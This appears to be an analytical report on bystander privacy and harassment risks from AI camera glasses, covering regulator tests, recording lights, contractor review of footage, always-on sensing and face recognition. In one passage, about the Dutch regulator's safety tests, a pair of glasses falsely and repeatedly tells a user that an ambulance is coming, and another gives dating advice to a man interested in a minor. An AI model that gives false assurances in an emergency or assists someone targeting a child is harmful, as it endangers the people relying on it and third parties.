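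Four researchers at the University of Sydney analysed 350 public Instagram videos from 2023 to 2026 linked to communities of "pick-up artists", men who teach or perform techniques for approaching women. Cole's *Researchers Show How Meta's 'Pervert Glasses' Are Used to Harass Women* (2026) covers their preprint, *Harm Through the '#RizzCam'*. In a subset of covert videos, the researchers classified about 60% of the interactions as potential harassment, according to the University of Sydney's *Smart glasses pose new harassment risks, new research suggests* (2026). Commenters abused the woman in about 43% of the videos, and some revealed her personal details.

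Those figures come from pick-up videos, which the researchers chose from among the worst uses of the glasses, so they don't show how a typical wearer behaves. Hong (2026), in *People are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being filmed*, reports that the harassment was more severe where the recording looked more covert. The glasses may embolden men who would otherwise have behaved better, but men who intend to harass women may also prefer a hidden camera. If the second explanation is right, some of this harassment would continue without the glasses.

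### Intimate and medical settings

The evidence is thinner for places where people expect the most privacy. Tech Times UK's *Woman's Date Secretly Filmed Their Night With Meta Glasses* (2026) reports a woman's account of a date who filmed their evening and posted it. In the most serious allegation, police in Boston charged a man on 18 August over filming children as they changed at a public pond, according to YAC News.

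None of these cases took place in a doctor's office or a hospital. The CNIL names medical offices, changing rooms and toilets as places where the glasses raise new legal and ethical issues, and the bystanders in Wang's study were more concerned about the hospital scene than any other except the gym. Their concern is reasonable, since a single clip from a consulting room could reveal a diagnosis, but the harm is still hypothetical.

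| Harm | Counted | Individual cases | Feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men film women they approach | About 30 reports to e-Enfance in 2026 | Police or prosecutors' cases in France, Spain, South Korea and Japan | People censor themselves because anyone might be recording |
| Men post the footage for attention or money | Abusive comments on about 43% of 350 pick-up videos | Alice's 40,000 views and the removal fee | Viewers trace a woman to her home |
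| Filming in intimate places | No count | A date in 2026; children at a Boston pond | Covert filming in toilets and changing rooms |
| Filming in medical places | No count | None among the cases above | Exposure of patients |
| Filming at work | About 10 complaints to the CNIL | Women at work in the Sydney videos | Colleagues stop speaking freely |

Women and girls bear most of the documented harm. This is partly because e-Enfance specialises in online abuse of the young and the Sydney researchers studied men who approach women. But the police cases show the same pattern, and women in the French survey were also warier of the glasses. Other groups may be at particular risk of harm that no one has counted. In 2013 one of Denning's interviewees, a social services worker, feared that footage could help violent men find former partners who had fled. Another, a foster parent, worried that someone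 might identify her foster children.

### How the evidence misleads

Survey answers are a poor forecast of what people will do. Depending on the scene, between 65% and 90% of Wang's bystanders said they would act to protect themselves, most often by avoiding the camera. But the researchers had told them that somebody nearby was recording, while Alice and the women in the French reports could not avoid a camera they didn't know about. Downloads of Nearby Glasses, an app that alerts people when smart glasses are close by, are better evidence of behaviour. Hong reports more than 100,000, which shows that some people worry enough to do something, but that is a tiny number compared with the 86% of French adults who said they would mind.

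Press coverage distorts the evidence too. Journalists have more reason to write about a man who humiliated a stranger than about the thousands who filmed their holidays. A case in one country also prompts reporters to look for others, so the number of stories can grow faster than the number of incidents. The incident monitor behind OECD's *Meta Smart Glasses Spark Privacy Violations and Regulatory Response* (2026) draws on news coverage, so the number of entries partly depends on how interested newspapers are. Publicity may also explain some of the rise from 20 to 30 reports at e-Enfance within weeks of its public warning, since more women would have known whom to call.

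Figures and other details can change as people repeat them. Hong wrote that 60% of over 350 videos involved potential harassment, but the university had given that share only for the covert videos. MLex's *Connected glasses raise privacy concerns, French privacy watchdog says* (2026) attributed the French 67% to "surveyed users", although only 1% of the people in that survey owned a pair. YAC News put Meta's name in its headline about the police cases, but the agency report in B.T.'s *Frankrig undersøger brug af intelligente briller til at filme kvinder* (2026) did not specify the brand in the Paris cases.

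The official counts are almost certainly too low. A woman can only report a video she has found, and Alice found hers because a friend happened to see it. A man can also film dozens of women before anyone complains. If 1% of French adults own a pair, France has roughly half a million owners, and 30 reports in nine months come to fewer than one for every 10,000 of them. That low rate is weak evidence that misuse is rare, because the reports give only a minimum for the harm in France and can't show how much higher the real number is.

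## Testing whether a bystander can tell that the camera is on

Alice, the woman in the BBC's case, learned that a stranger had filmed her only after he had posted the video. Makers of camera glasses rely mainly on the recording light to prevent this. If the light works, bystanders learn of the camera in time to turn away, object or leave. That would make the third premise of the case for a halt, that bystanders can't notice the capture or refuse it, much weaker.

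### Four steps between the light and the bystander

For the light to protect someone, it has to come on, the person has to see it, they have to understand that it means recording, and they need time to do something about it. Each step depends on the ones before it, so the chance that the light protects a given bystander is a product:

P(on) × P(seen, if on) × P(understood, if seen) × P(time to act, if understood)

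These figures are illustrative, not measured. Suppose the light always comes on, half of bystanders see it, half of those who see it know what it means, and 40% of those who know have time to react. The chance that a bystander gets a useful warning is then 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, so nine in ten don't benefit from the light even though it works as designed.

Because the chances of each step multiply, perfecting one step still leaves the result limited by the others. In this illustration, a lamp so bright that everyone noticed it would raise the chance from 10% to 20%. If everyone also knew what it meant, the chance would reach 40%. The other 60% would still lack time to react, and a brighter lamp wouldn't help them if it lit up at the moment of capture. Still photos are the hardest case, because the picture exists before anyone can react. Someone who notices a long video late can still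 avoid the rest of it.

A light can also help when the person being filmed misses it but someone else nearby notices. With the same invented figures, a quarter of people would see the light and understand it. If five people are nearby and each notices independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.75^5, or about 76%. A wearer who expects somebody to notice may decide not to film. This would help people in a busy café more than a woman whom a man approaches on a quiet street.

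The first step fails for some uses, however good the light is. On newer Meta models, the light stays off when the camera takes an image only to answer a question. The CNIL notes that lights are absent for certain uses and that their range is too limited to be sufficient for the rest. If a camera ran constantly, its light would always be on and would no longer tell anyone when to be careful.

### The Dutch regulator's tests of six models

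In September and October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), tested six pairs of AI camera glasses on sale in the Netherlands. It announced the results on 19 November and set them out in a report, *RAN special: AI-camerabrillen onder de loep* (roughly, "AI camera glasses under the magnifying glass"). The AP examined the recording lights, data handling and software security. It also tested two of the pairs in simulated situations where people's safety was at stake.

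Only one of the six pairs of glasses had a recording light that stood out from some distance in everyday light, according to anoni.net's *The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses* (2026). Most of the other lights were white, and some were too dim or didn't blink. Five of the six pairs kept recording after the testers covered the light, although the manufacturers had said this should be impossible. Each test had only one pass, so at most one of the six models passed both.

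The AP's report also says that glasses can detect a covered light and stop recording, and one pair did so. The five failures therefore came from how the makers designed or built the glasses, and a redesign could correct them. They support a halt on glasses in their current form rather than a full halt.

The AP also found faults that a recording light would not reveal to bystanders. Every AI feature it tested processed data on external servers, mostly outside the European Union. Wearers could not find out which AI models handled the data or which companies received it, and those companies might use it to train new models. One pair sent traffic to a server in China, although its app's privacy statement named Singapore. A bystander who noticed the light and asked where the footage was going would not get a reliable answer, even from an honest wearer.

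Several pairs also had a serious security flaw that let someone nearby connect without the wearer's login details and take photos or videos, or retrieve pictures the wearer had not yet copied to the phone. One pair made a recording during the tests without its user noticing. Both findings weaken the assumption that the wearer decides when to record and the light alerts everyone else. Asking the wearer to stop won't help if a third person is operating the camera.

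Leudal.nieuws.nl's *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af* (2026), which carries the AP's announcement, describes a safety test in which a user asked for advice on resuscitation during a simulated emergency. One pair of glasses repeatedly told the user that an ambulance was on its way, although nobody had called one. A pair also gave dating advice to an adult who said he was interested in a minor. The glasses made mistakes with medicine leaflets, extreme weather warnings and safety warnings on toys for young children.

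### What the AP advised, and the brands it did not name

The AP advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for general use at present. Its vice-chair, Monique Verdier, said that the makers of the glasses it examined had not earned people's trust. The advice rests both on how hard the glasses are for a bystander to notice and on the wrong answers their assistants give in an emergency. The wrong answers mainly endanger the wearer and anyone the wearer is trying to help, so only the first problem supports an argument about bystanders' privacy.

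The AP asked makers to ensure that bystanders can clearly see when the camera is filming and that wearers can't easily hide the light while recording. It also wants better security, more reliable AI and clear information on where data goes. It did not call for a ban. Verdier argued that banning everything would bring some relief at first but would not be sustainable, and that society has to learn to deal with risky AI products. The AP also sees legitimate uses for the glasses, including for people with poor sight or low literacy.

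Bits of Freedom's *Toezichthouder laat, ondanks veiligheidsrisico's, gluurbrillen op de markt* (2026) attacked this as far too weak. Evelyn Austin, director of the Dutch digital rights group, pointed out that the AP itself called the risks very large and far-reaching. She argued that consumer organisations can review products but a regulator's job is to enforce privacy law, so the AP should take the glasses off the market. Her objection is reasonable for existing models, because advice to shoppers does nothing for bystanders. It doesn't show that a model with a visible, tamper-resistant light would also have to be withdrawn.

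Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026) reports that the AP did not name the six models because it had tested only a sample. Naming them might have suggested that the untested models were safe. But without the names, shoppers can't choose the pair with the visible light, its maker gets no credit for it, and rivals can suggest that the bad results came from other companies' glasses.

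Without the names, it is also hard to say what the results imply for the glasses bystanders encounter. The AP's "one in six" counts each model equally, although Meta makes most of the glasses sold. Most of the glasses in use could therefore have a noticeable light or a poor one, depending on which of the six pairs was Meta's.

### Tests that name Meta's glasses

The Dutch Consumers' Association did name the brand it tested. On 10 September it reported that wearers of the Ray-Ban Meta can use the camera relatively easily without people nearby realising, according to ioplus' *Consumer Association warns* (2026). It called for a European ban on the glasses in their current form, which would leave Meta free to sell an improved version. After looking at a single product, the association went further than the AP did two months later.

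Hamburg's data protection authority tested the same brand. Its commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, told the German broadcaster ARD that the light was too faint to see reliably in normal daylight. *Meta Glasses Face Growing Privacy Scrutiny Across Europe* (Carey, 2026) reported his remarks in August. Fuchs also said an outright ban on smart glasses could be possible. Luxembourg's data protection authority says indicator lights can be hard to see depending on the lighting and viewing angle. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ says Meta's light is not necessarily easy to spot even from close by, particularly on a sunny day.

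These findings make it unlikely that Meta's light is much better than the AP's results suggest. If anything, they probably overstate how noticeable the lights are, because a tester at a regulator knows that the glasses have a light and roughly where it is, while someone reading on a train has no reason to look for one.

Meta says that the camera stops working when someone covers the light. Hamburg's investigators tested this claim too and got round the safeguard in more than one way, according to PPC Land's *hamburg regulator finds ray ban meta glasses expose bystanders without consent*. The safeguard still stops the simplest attempts, and many people who would cover the light on impulse wouldn't bother to look for a way round it, but a man who films women to sell coaching videos has a reason to persist.

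### How the makers have responded

In July 2026, according to anoni.net, Meta announced a further change that would make its glasses disable the camera when they detect that someone has physically tampered with the light or destroyed it. Some owners pay others to disable the light. Meta also said it would remove advertisements and accounts that sell such modifications from its own platforms, though sellers could still advertise elsewhere.

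The AP ran its tests after this announcement but withheld the brands, so its results can't show whether Meta's change works. The Consumers' Association also published after July. Neither result settles the question, partly because an announced change takes time to reach glasses that people already own.

Before selling its first pair, Samsung met South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission in late July, the news agency Newsis reported. They discussed a light or sound that would let people nearby notice that the camera is on. Samsung claims that its camera stops immediately if someone covers or damages the light. Manufacturers gave the AP similar assurances, but most of the glasses it tested kept recording, so Samsung's claim needs an independent test once the glasses go on sale.

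Tamper protection affects only the first of the four steps. If one wearer in 20 covered the light, the average bystander's chance of protection in the earlier illustration would fall only from 10% to 9.5%, but it would fall to zero for the people those wearers film. Those wearers are also the most likely to be filming someone who would object. A visible light mainly protects bystanders near honest or careless wearers, and protecting people near dishonest ones requires a light that the wearer can't defeat.

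The reports from France, Brussels and Britain rarely make clear whether a woman who didn't realise a man was filming her missed a working light or whether he had covered it. If police and helplines asked about this and examined the footage or the glasses where they could, makers would know which fault to fix first. The light should be easiest to notice in face-to-face encounters, since the woman is standing close to the man and often looking at his face.

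### Signals other than a small white light

Access Now suggested a red light and a loud beep, and both are still options. The available signals help with different steps in realizing that a camera is on, and each one doesn't work for some bystanders.

| Signal | What it improves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Larger, brighter light | More people see it in daylight | People looking elsewhere or standing behind the wearer |
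| Red light | More people understand it, because many cameras already use red for recording | People who never see the light, and some colour-blind people |
| Beep before capture | Reaches people who aren't looking, and gives them a moment to react | Deaf people, noisy places, and anyone who arrives after the beep |
| Cover that slides over the lens | Shows that the camera can't film while the cover is closed | Whether an open lens is filming, and anything the microphone picks up |
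| Radio message to nearby phones | Could say that the camera is recording, even when the glasses are out of sight | People without a phone or the right software, and glasses that someone has altered to stay silent |

A beep two seconds before a photo would give someone time to turn away, which a lamp that comes on with the shutter doesn't. Phones sold in Japan and South Korea have played a shutter sound for years, so many people there would understand a beep immediately. But it would be a nuisance to wearers filming a concert or a sleeping baby, and it would alert everyone nearby each time a blind wearer asked the assistant about a shop sign. A maker might reasonably use a sound for pictures that the glasses keep and a quieter signal for the rest.

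A lens cover also fails more safely than a lamp. A lamp that someone has covered or broken looks the same as one that is off, so the bystander wrongly concludes that the camera isn't recording. If the cover is missing or broken, the lens is exposed and the bystander concludes that the camera might be recording, which is a much less harmful mistake. But many wearers would presumably leave the cover open all day for convenience, and people would soon learn to ignore an open lens. The cover also has to be large enough to see from a few metres away, which is a problem for makers who want their frames to pass for ordinary glasses.

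A radio signal could carry the most information, but it would require the most from bystanders and manufacturers. All glasses makers would have to use the same format, and phone makers would have to build in a way to receive it. Radio passes through walls, so a phone might warn its owner about a neighbour filming at home. Constant broadcasting would also make wearers easier to track, reducing their own privacy.

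A signal that only informs people would burden wearers less than the permission system they found so inconvenient in Wang's study, but it would also give bystanders less say.

### Apps that look for nearby glasses

Instead of waiting for the makers to act, some bystanders use the Nearby Glasses app, which detects radio signals that the glasses already send out. Bluetooth devices regularly broadcast short messages so that phones can find them, and these messages can contain a number that identifies the manufacturer. According to anoni.net, the app compares these numbers and the device names with a list that includes Meta, Luxottica and Snap, and alerts its user to a match.

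The app misses brands that are not on its list, and it can mistake a virtual reality headset for glasses from the same company. The iPhone version can't keep scanning in the background, so it helps only people who remember to open it. The main limitation is that neither the app nor ZuckOff, another detector, can tell whether the glasses are recording.

Because of that limitation, even with a perfect detector, only about one alert in 24 would come while the camera was recording if the owner used a full battery charge on filming every day. For an owner who films for four minutes a day, it would be one in 240. If 1% of people in a railway station wore the glasses, someone who passed 1,000 people there could expect ten alerts, nearly all about wearers who weren't recording. Users would probably start to ignore the app, and a few might confront wearers who had done nothing wrong.

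A man who walks up to a woman he doesn't know in a park and starts an odd conversation is much more likely to be filming than a random owner of the glasses, so an alert at that moment is worth having. The apps are therefore most useful to people who already have a reason to be suspicious. They also leave the work to the bystander, who has to know about the glasses, install the software and keep checking a phone because of a product someone else bought.

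### What a fair field test would measure

Regulators have mostly tested the recording light itself. To find out whether it protects anyone, researchers would have to test people who don't know there is anything to notice. They could repeat Denning's café study in Seattle using current models with a working light and a camera that stores nothing, which would let them study covert filming without secretly filming anyone. They would still have to explain the study afterwards and let people withdraw their answers.

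Interviewers should begin with an open question, such as whether the person noticed anything about the people around them, and only then ask about glasses, lights and recording. The order matters because few people in the French survey mentioned privacy until the pollsters raised it. The answers would show how many people saw the light, how many of those knew what it meant, and how many could have done something before the recording ended. An observer with a stopwatch could measure the last figure better than an interviewer, since people are poor judges of how quickly they would have reacted.

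Some sessions should be run with the light off. If 30% of people say they noticed a light when it was on, and 8% say so when it was off, the light accounts for only about 22 percentage points. (These figures are also invented.) In other sessions, the researcher should openly hold up a phone to film instead of wearing the glasses. Comparing the two in the same places and at the same distances would test whether people really notice a raised phone more often than the glasses. It would also help set a sensible pass mark, because it would be unfair to require everyone to notice the glasses if a third of people miss the phone.

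The test should include settings where people are likely to miss the light, such as a sunny street, a dim bar and a crowded train. It should also include the face-to-face conversation that recurs in the French reports, with an actor who approaches people as the women described but without humiliating them. Participants should include older people and people with poor eyesight. Researchers would need to repeat the test after a year or two, because as the glasses spread, people may learn what the light means or stop paying attention to it.

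These tests would need more people than the 31 Denning interviewed. With a sample that small, a result near 50% could be off by about 18 percentage points in either direction. To measure a share near 10% to within three points, researchers would need about 385 people (1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.03²) in each condition. Testing three conditions (light on, light off and a raised phone) would take about 1,155 people for each model and setting. A company that sells millions of pairs a year could afford that for its main models and the settings that matter most.

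The trial of the lamp itself should stay separate. Independent testers should try to defeat the tamper protection on glasses bought in ordinary shops, and try again after each major software update. They should give the maker time to fix what they find, keep the technique to themselves, and publish the result with the name of the model.

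## Following the footage, from single clips to always-on sensing

Even a recording light that everyone noticed would only warn people that they were being filmed. The third premise of the case for a halt also includes the claim that bystanders can't undo the recording. Whether they can depends on where the footage goes next, which on Meta's glasses depends on what the wearer asked for. Asking the assistant a question feels less like filming than saving a video does, but it gives Meta more data.

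### A saved video

Suppose a wearer films her friends in a restaurant and catches the couple at the table behind them. The video stays on the glasses until the app imports it to her phone, and the import then removes it from the glasses, according to Meta's *How media storage works with AI glasses*. Meta turns automatic import on by default, so this usually happens without her help once she folds the glasses or puts them in their charging case. HTC's glasses also keep media on the frame until the owner imports it, according to VIVE's *Where is my media saved?*

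Meta (2026) tells owners that "you, and only you" can see these files until you share them. An optional setting called cloud media copies photos and videos to Meta's servers, which delete them after 30 days, according to Meta's *Learn more about cloud media on AI glasses*. Meta says it doesn't train AI on this material or use it for advertising, as Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* reports. MacRumors (2025) had reported that Meta could use media sent to its servers through cloud processing to improve its products, so either the policy has changed or Meta had explained it badly.

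The couple have no setting that lets them control the video, but they can ask her to delete it. Deleting it in the app before she shares it also removes it from her phone and Meta's cloud. She has less time to reconsider if she shares by voice. The voice command that posts a photo to Instants, Instagram's view-once format, sends it without a preview, according to Meta's *How to share photos and videos with AI glasses*.

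### A question to the assistant

Now she asks the glasses to translate the menu, and the couple are in view again. Meta says that her question, the photo sent to its servers and the answer all appear in the app's chat history. The photo isn't saved to her photo library, but Engadget reports that Meta stores it and that contractors review and label such images to train the company's AI.

Meta's help page for the feature sets no time limit on storing the images, but its *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025) does set limits for sound. Under the notice, Meta keeps recordings and transcripts for up to a year unless the wearer deletes them sooner. If the glasses start listening by mistake, Meta deletes the recording within 90 days of detecting the mistake, so it is unclear how long it keeps a recording when the mistake goes undetected. The notice counts background sound as part of the recording,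 so it could include the couple's conversation. Meta changes the pitch of recordings before its reviewers hear them, which disguises the voice but leaves the words intact.

Wearers in the United States lost the option to refuse voice storage in April 2025, while those in the EU still have it. All wearers can delete past interactions or switch off the "Hey Meta" command. Meta states that a separate choice about sharing "Additional Data" doesn't cover photos or videos, though it is easy to mistake for a privacy control over images. In the EU, Meta began using people's interactions with the assistant to improve its AI on 27 May 2026.

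That date comes from a question-and-answer sheet that Meta wrote for shop staff. The sheet makes wearers responsible for getting consent before they take a photo or video, but hardly anyone would think to ask people at the next table for consent before translating a menu. It also advises staff to acknowledge a customer's worries and then move on to "photo privacy and the bystander LED". Both topics are about saved photos and videos, the kind of footage Meta receives least of.

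### A livestream

Meta allows only the first generation of Ray-Ban Meta glasses, from 2023, to stream to Facebook and Instagram. Owners of other models can share their view on a video call, which reaches only the people on the call. A stream passes from the glasses through the phone to the platform and then to everyone watching. Any viewer can save a copy with a screen recorder, so deleting the stream later may achieve little.

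Unlike a saved video, a stream also lets any viewer who recognises the couple know where they are now. That matters little to most diners, but it matters a great deal to someone hiding from a violent former partner.

Once footage is public, Meta's rules against harassment, nudity and privacy violations apply, and the couple can report it. But they have to find it first, and a broadcast may be over by then. They have no comparable way to complain about the menu photo, which they have almost no chance of discovering.

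| | Saved video | Question to the assistant | Livestream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it goes | Glasses, then phone, and Meta's servers if cloud media is on | Meta's servers | Facebook or Instagram |
| Who can see it | The wearer and anyone she shares it with | The wearer, Meta and sometimes its contractors | Everyone who can watch the stream |
| How long it lasts | Until the wearer deletes it, or 30 days in Meta's cloud | Up to a year for voice, with no stated limit for images | As long as any viewer keeps a copy |
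| What the wearer controls | Import, cloud media, sharing and deletion | Deletion and "Hey Meta", plus voice storage in the EU | When to start and stop, and who can watch |
| What the bystander controls | Nothing, beyond asking the wearer to delete it | Nothing, beyond asking a wearer who may not realise there is a photo | A report to the platform, after finding the stream |

### What the reviewers in Nairobi saw

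On 27 February, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, working with the Kenyan freelance journalist Naipanoi Lepapa, reported on the human review of footage from Meta's AI glasses. Their sources were workers in Nairobi at Sama, an outsourcing company that labelled images and sound from the glasses to train Meta's AI. The workers described footage of people undressing, using the toilet, having sex and entering credit card details, according to TechCabal's summary of the report, *Kenyan workers training Meta's AI glasses*. "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies," one said (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

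Meta told the BBC that contractors sometimes review what people share with Meta AI, after filtering that includes blurring faces. People who spoke to the Swedish newspapers said the filters sometimes fail, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments*. Meta acknowledges the reviews, so the dispute is about how well the filters work and whether wearers understood that people might see their footage. The workers' accounts are good evidence that such footage reached them, but not of how often it did.

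The reports leave some doubt about how bathroom footage reached the contractors. Few people would ask an assistant a question while undressing, so a likely explanation is that the wearer forgot a session was running or started one by accident. According to WeeTracker's *Meta's Smart Glasses Send Intimate User Footage To Kenyan Contractors, Investigation Finds* (2026), the investigation claimed that wearers could not disable the AI feature that collects the data. Meta's terms, however, let them turn off "Hey Meta". Both can be true if wearers can turn the assistant off but can't use it without sending Meta the images.

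Some of the people in this footage were presumably the wearers' partners and relatives. They are bystanders too, but the debate about cafés and streets tends to overlook them. A woman changing in her own bedroom while her husband wears the glasses has a much stronger claim to privacy than a passer-by, and no reason to expect that people in another country would see her.

Less than two months after the report, Meta ended its contract with Sama, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). Meta later told Engadget that it still sometimes uses contractors, so the practice continued with different workers. Ending the contract may make workers at other firms more reluctant to talk to journalists, who are for now the public's main source of information about the reviews.

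Members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission whether Meta had broken the GDPR. Digital Watch's *EU pressures Meta over alleged smart glasses privacy breaches* summarises their concerns, which included consent and the transfer of Europeans' data to Kenya. The Commission has not recognised Kenya's data protection as adequate, so Meta would need contractual safeguards to send the data there. The members also asked whether the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's proposed changes to its digital laws, would weaken protection further. A lawsuit over the footage is under way in the United States.

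### Sensing that doesn't wait for a command

Two features already on sale come close to always-on sensing. According to Meta's *How to use live AI on AI glasses*, the wearer starts a Live AI session by voice, and the camera and microphone then run continuously so that the assistant can answer faster. The wearer can review and delete the transcripts. According to Meta's *How to use autocapture on AI glasses*, once the wearer starts an Autocapture session, the glasses take a continuous series of low-resolution images. They record a clip when the AI recognises something worth keeping, such as a birthday cake or a goal.

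Meta's documents conflict on the recording light. The sheet for shop staff tells customers that the light stays on throughout a Live AI session. *Bystander Privacy* lists AI features among the uses that leave it off, except on the 2023 model. A bystander who had read both could not be sure that an unlit light meant no Live AI session was running.

In July the Financial Times reported that Meta was testing prototype "super-sensing" glasses that would collect sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds, so that the wearer could later ask the assistant about anything she had seen or heard. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) relays the report and Meta's response in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*. Meta would not store the raw footage and sound, and the wearer could not retrieve them. Executives had discussed leaving the recording light off, though the plans could still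 change.

If the glasses can answer a question in the evening about a conversation that morning, some record of it has to be stored. Meta has not described what that record would be. The obvious candidates are a transcript, written descriptions of the photos, or numerical summaries that the AI can search, all made from the original sound and pictures.

The idea predates the July report. Biometric Update's *Meta trims smart glasses privacy policy ahead of possible FRT integration* covered an earlier account by The Information, in which the glasses might remind their owner to pick up her keys and would also name people. Mixed's *Meta reportedly planning to add facial recognition to Ray-Ban Smart Glasses*, drawing on the same account, says the feature would probably be off by default. One source told The Information that Mark Zuckerberg had questioned whether the light should come on.

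Meta's spokeswoman Dina El-Kassaby declined to comment on prototypes, but pointed to the company's Aria research glasses as an example of helping people without taking photos and videos as traditional cameras do. TechSpot's *Meta's new smart glasses skip the cameras* (2026) reports that Meta announced glasses with no camera in September and began selling them in October for $349. They make calls, so they still have microphones. The July reports are still the latest on super-sensing, and Meta has neither confirmed a release nor ruled one out.

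MacRumors' *Meta's 'Super Sensing' Prototype Glasses Quietly Record Everything* (2026) notes that the super sensing features could reach existing glasses through a software update. Millions of people already own a pair, and a regulator or shop that allows the glasses because of what they do today could find that they do something else next year.

### Why this is a different product for the bystander

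Always-on sensing would affect many more people. If 1% of people owned the glasses and each owner filmed for four minutes a day, someone passing 100 strangers would have about a 0.4% chance of passing a pair that was recording. If every owner used always-on sensing, the chance would be 63%. Even if only one in ten did, it would be nearly 10%. A pair taking one photo every five seconds would take 11,520 photos in 16 hours of wear.

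Current batteries cannot come close to supporting always-on sensing. Mixed reported that Live AI would initially run for at most 30 minutes at a time, and a full charge covers about 40 minutes of video. This limit protects bystanders for now, but manufacturers are working hard to remove it.

The recording light also stops working as a warning, since a light that never goes off can't show bystanders when to turn away. Tom's Guide's *I praised Meta's smart glasses privacy update yesterday* gives the reported reason for leaving it off as "LED fatigue", the worry that people would ignore a light that was always on. Meta already gives much the same reason for keeping the light off when the assistant uses the camera.

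A lamp that stayed lit would still let strangers tell sensing glasses from ordinary ones, though, which they can't otherwise do. A maker could use a steady light for sensing and a blinking one for saved pictures, so that bystanders could tell the two apart. The drawback is that wearers would have a light on their faces all day. Any reluctance to accept that would be some evidence of how they expect other people to react.

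Even knowing about the camera would help bystanders less if it were always on. A bystander can turn away from a photo or step out of a ten-second clip, but a friend at dinner can't turn away for two hours. She can only leave or ask the wearer to take the glasses off.

Deleting the pictures removes only some of the harm. The woman on the train told a friend that her marriage was ending. Always-on glasses across the aisle might keep no image or sound of her, only a line such as "Woman opposite, getting off at Lyon, is leaving her husband, hasn't told the children." A video of the journey would take an hour to watch, but the line turns up in a search for "Lyon". Text like this destroys obscurity more efficiently than footage does, because software has already found and interpreted the important part.

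Storage is no obstacle either. Someone who heard speech at 150 words a minute for 16 hours would collect 144,000 words. As text, these take up less than a megabyte, so an ordinary phone could hold a lifetime of such days.

The line may also be wrong, because software mishears and can attribute one person's words to another. With a recording, the woman could at least show that her friend was the one leaving her husband. Deleting the raw sound is meant to protect her, but it also removes her best defence because nobody can then check the summary.

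### Processing on the device

If the phone or glasses analyse the images on the device, the company never receives them. That would have kept the footage from reaching Nairobi, and it also protects bystanders if someone breaks into the company's servers or a court orders it to hand over data. It doesn't protect them from the wearer, who still gets the same transcript. The protection can also fail unnoticed, because small devices have limited power and makers are tempted to send harder questions to a server. A phone backup could also copy the results to the cloud.

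An outsider can test this defence fairly well. The tester disconnects the phone from the internet and sees whether the feature still works. If it does, she reconnects the phone and records how much data leaves it over several days, in case the software waits until night to upload. Encryption hides what is sent but not how much, and thousands of photos are hard to disguise as a few lines of text. The Dutch regulator's tests show that outsiders can also find out where the traffic goes. A maker could still change the behaviour in the next update, so passing the test once isn't conclusive.

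### Deleting the frames

The G7 compendium that CNIL published cites European regulators' view that companies should delete raw sensor data as soon as they have extracted what they need. If a company does so, no contractor can look at the frames later and no thief can steal them. But this protection depends on what the company counts as needed, and companies commonly make exceptions for fixing faults and improving the product. The extracted text also remains after the raw data is deleted. Meta decides "on a case-by-case basis" how long to keep the general sensor data its glasses generate (Meta, 2025).

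Deletion from a server is much harder to verify than processing on the device, because an outsider can't see what the server still holds. A tester could put an invented word on a poster, walk past it wearing the glasses, and later ask the assistant about the word and request a download of all her account data. If the word turns up, Meta kept it, but if it doesn't, Meta may still hold a copy that neither the assistant nor the download includes. Only an auditor with access to Meta's systems could check, and either Meta would have to grant that access or a regulator would have to require it.

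### Blurring faces

Blurring faces makes a reviewer less likely to recognise a stranger filmed in a kitchen. It leaves his voice, tattoos, name badge and surroundings unchanged, and a blurred face is little comfort to someone filmed naked. Meta describes blurring as a step before human review, which suggests that its servers receive the original image first.

Errors also add up over many photos, so a detection rate that sounds excellent for single photos can be poor for always-on sensing. Suppose the software finds 99% of faces (an invented figure) and the glasses photograph a dinner guest every five seconds for 20 minutes, taking 240 photos. If misses were independent, the chance that at least one photo shows his face clearly would be 1 − 0.99^240, or about 91%. In practice misses cluster, for instance in poor light, so the real chance would be lower for most guests and higher for those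 whose faces the software misses more often.

Testers could photograph consenting volunteers of different ages and skin tones in kitchens, bars and sunlight. But they need to see the version that reaches the reviewers, which may differ from the copy in the wearer's chat history. Meta could let an independent tester run a known set of images through its system and publish the share of faces that were still recognizable. That would also be a better response to the workers in Nairobi than a general assurance.

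### Signals that let bystanders opt out

Under this approach the bystander signals that she wants to be left out of the footage, perhaps by wearing a badge that the camera recognises or carrying a phone that broadcasts a refusal. It is the only one of these defences that lets her express a choice, but it also requires the most effort from her, since she has to know about the glasses, carry the signal everywhere and trust every manufacturer to obey it.

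Each way of opting out has a fault. To detect a badge, the glasses must process an image of the bystander wearing it, which the badge is meant to prevent. A phone signal shows that someone nearby refuses to be recorded, but not which of the six people in the picture she is. The glasses could then leave out everyone, which is safest for her and most annoying for the wearer. A register of people who refuse would need their faceprints, so it would create a gallery of the people who least want to be in one. And a wearer who pays someone to disable the recording light could presumably pay someone to make the glasses ignore a badge.

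When the glasses take ordinary photos, outsiders could check an opt-out signal more easily than any of the other defences. A tester puts on an opt-out badge, stands in front of a pair bought in a shop, and looks at the picture. Always-on sensing leaves no picture, so she would have to spend an hour with the wearer and then ask the assistant what it has stored about her.

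## Judging face recognition as a separate decision

Always-on glasses might keep a line of text about the woman on the train whose marriage was ending. That line would do her far more harm if it began with her name instead of "Woman opposite". Adding her name would require face recognition, and the objections to face recognition are first a reason to refuse to build that feature. They are a reason to stop building the glasses altogether only if companies can't be relied on to leave it out.

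### From a face to a name

Before computing a faceprint, the software finds a face in the picture and crops the picture around it. In the system Meta built for its glasses, a faceprint was a list of 2,048 numbers, according to the EFF, which examined the code. The software then scores how alike the new faceprint is to each one in the gallery. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

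score = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the faceprints, a · b is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. Two pictures of the same person usually score much higher than pictures of different people. The software shows the wearer the name with the highest score, or no name if every score is below a threshold.

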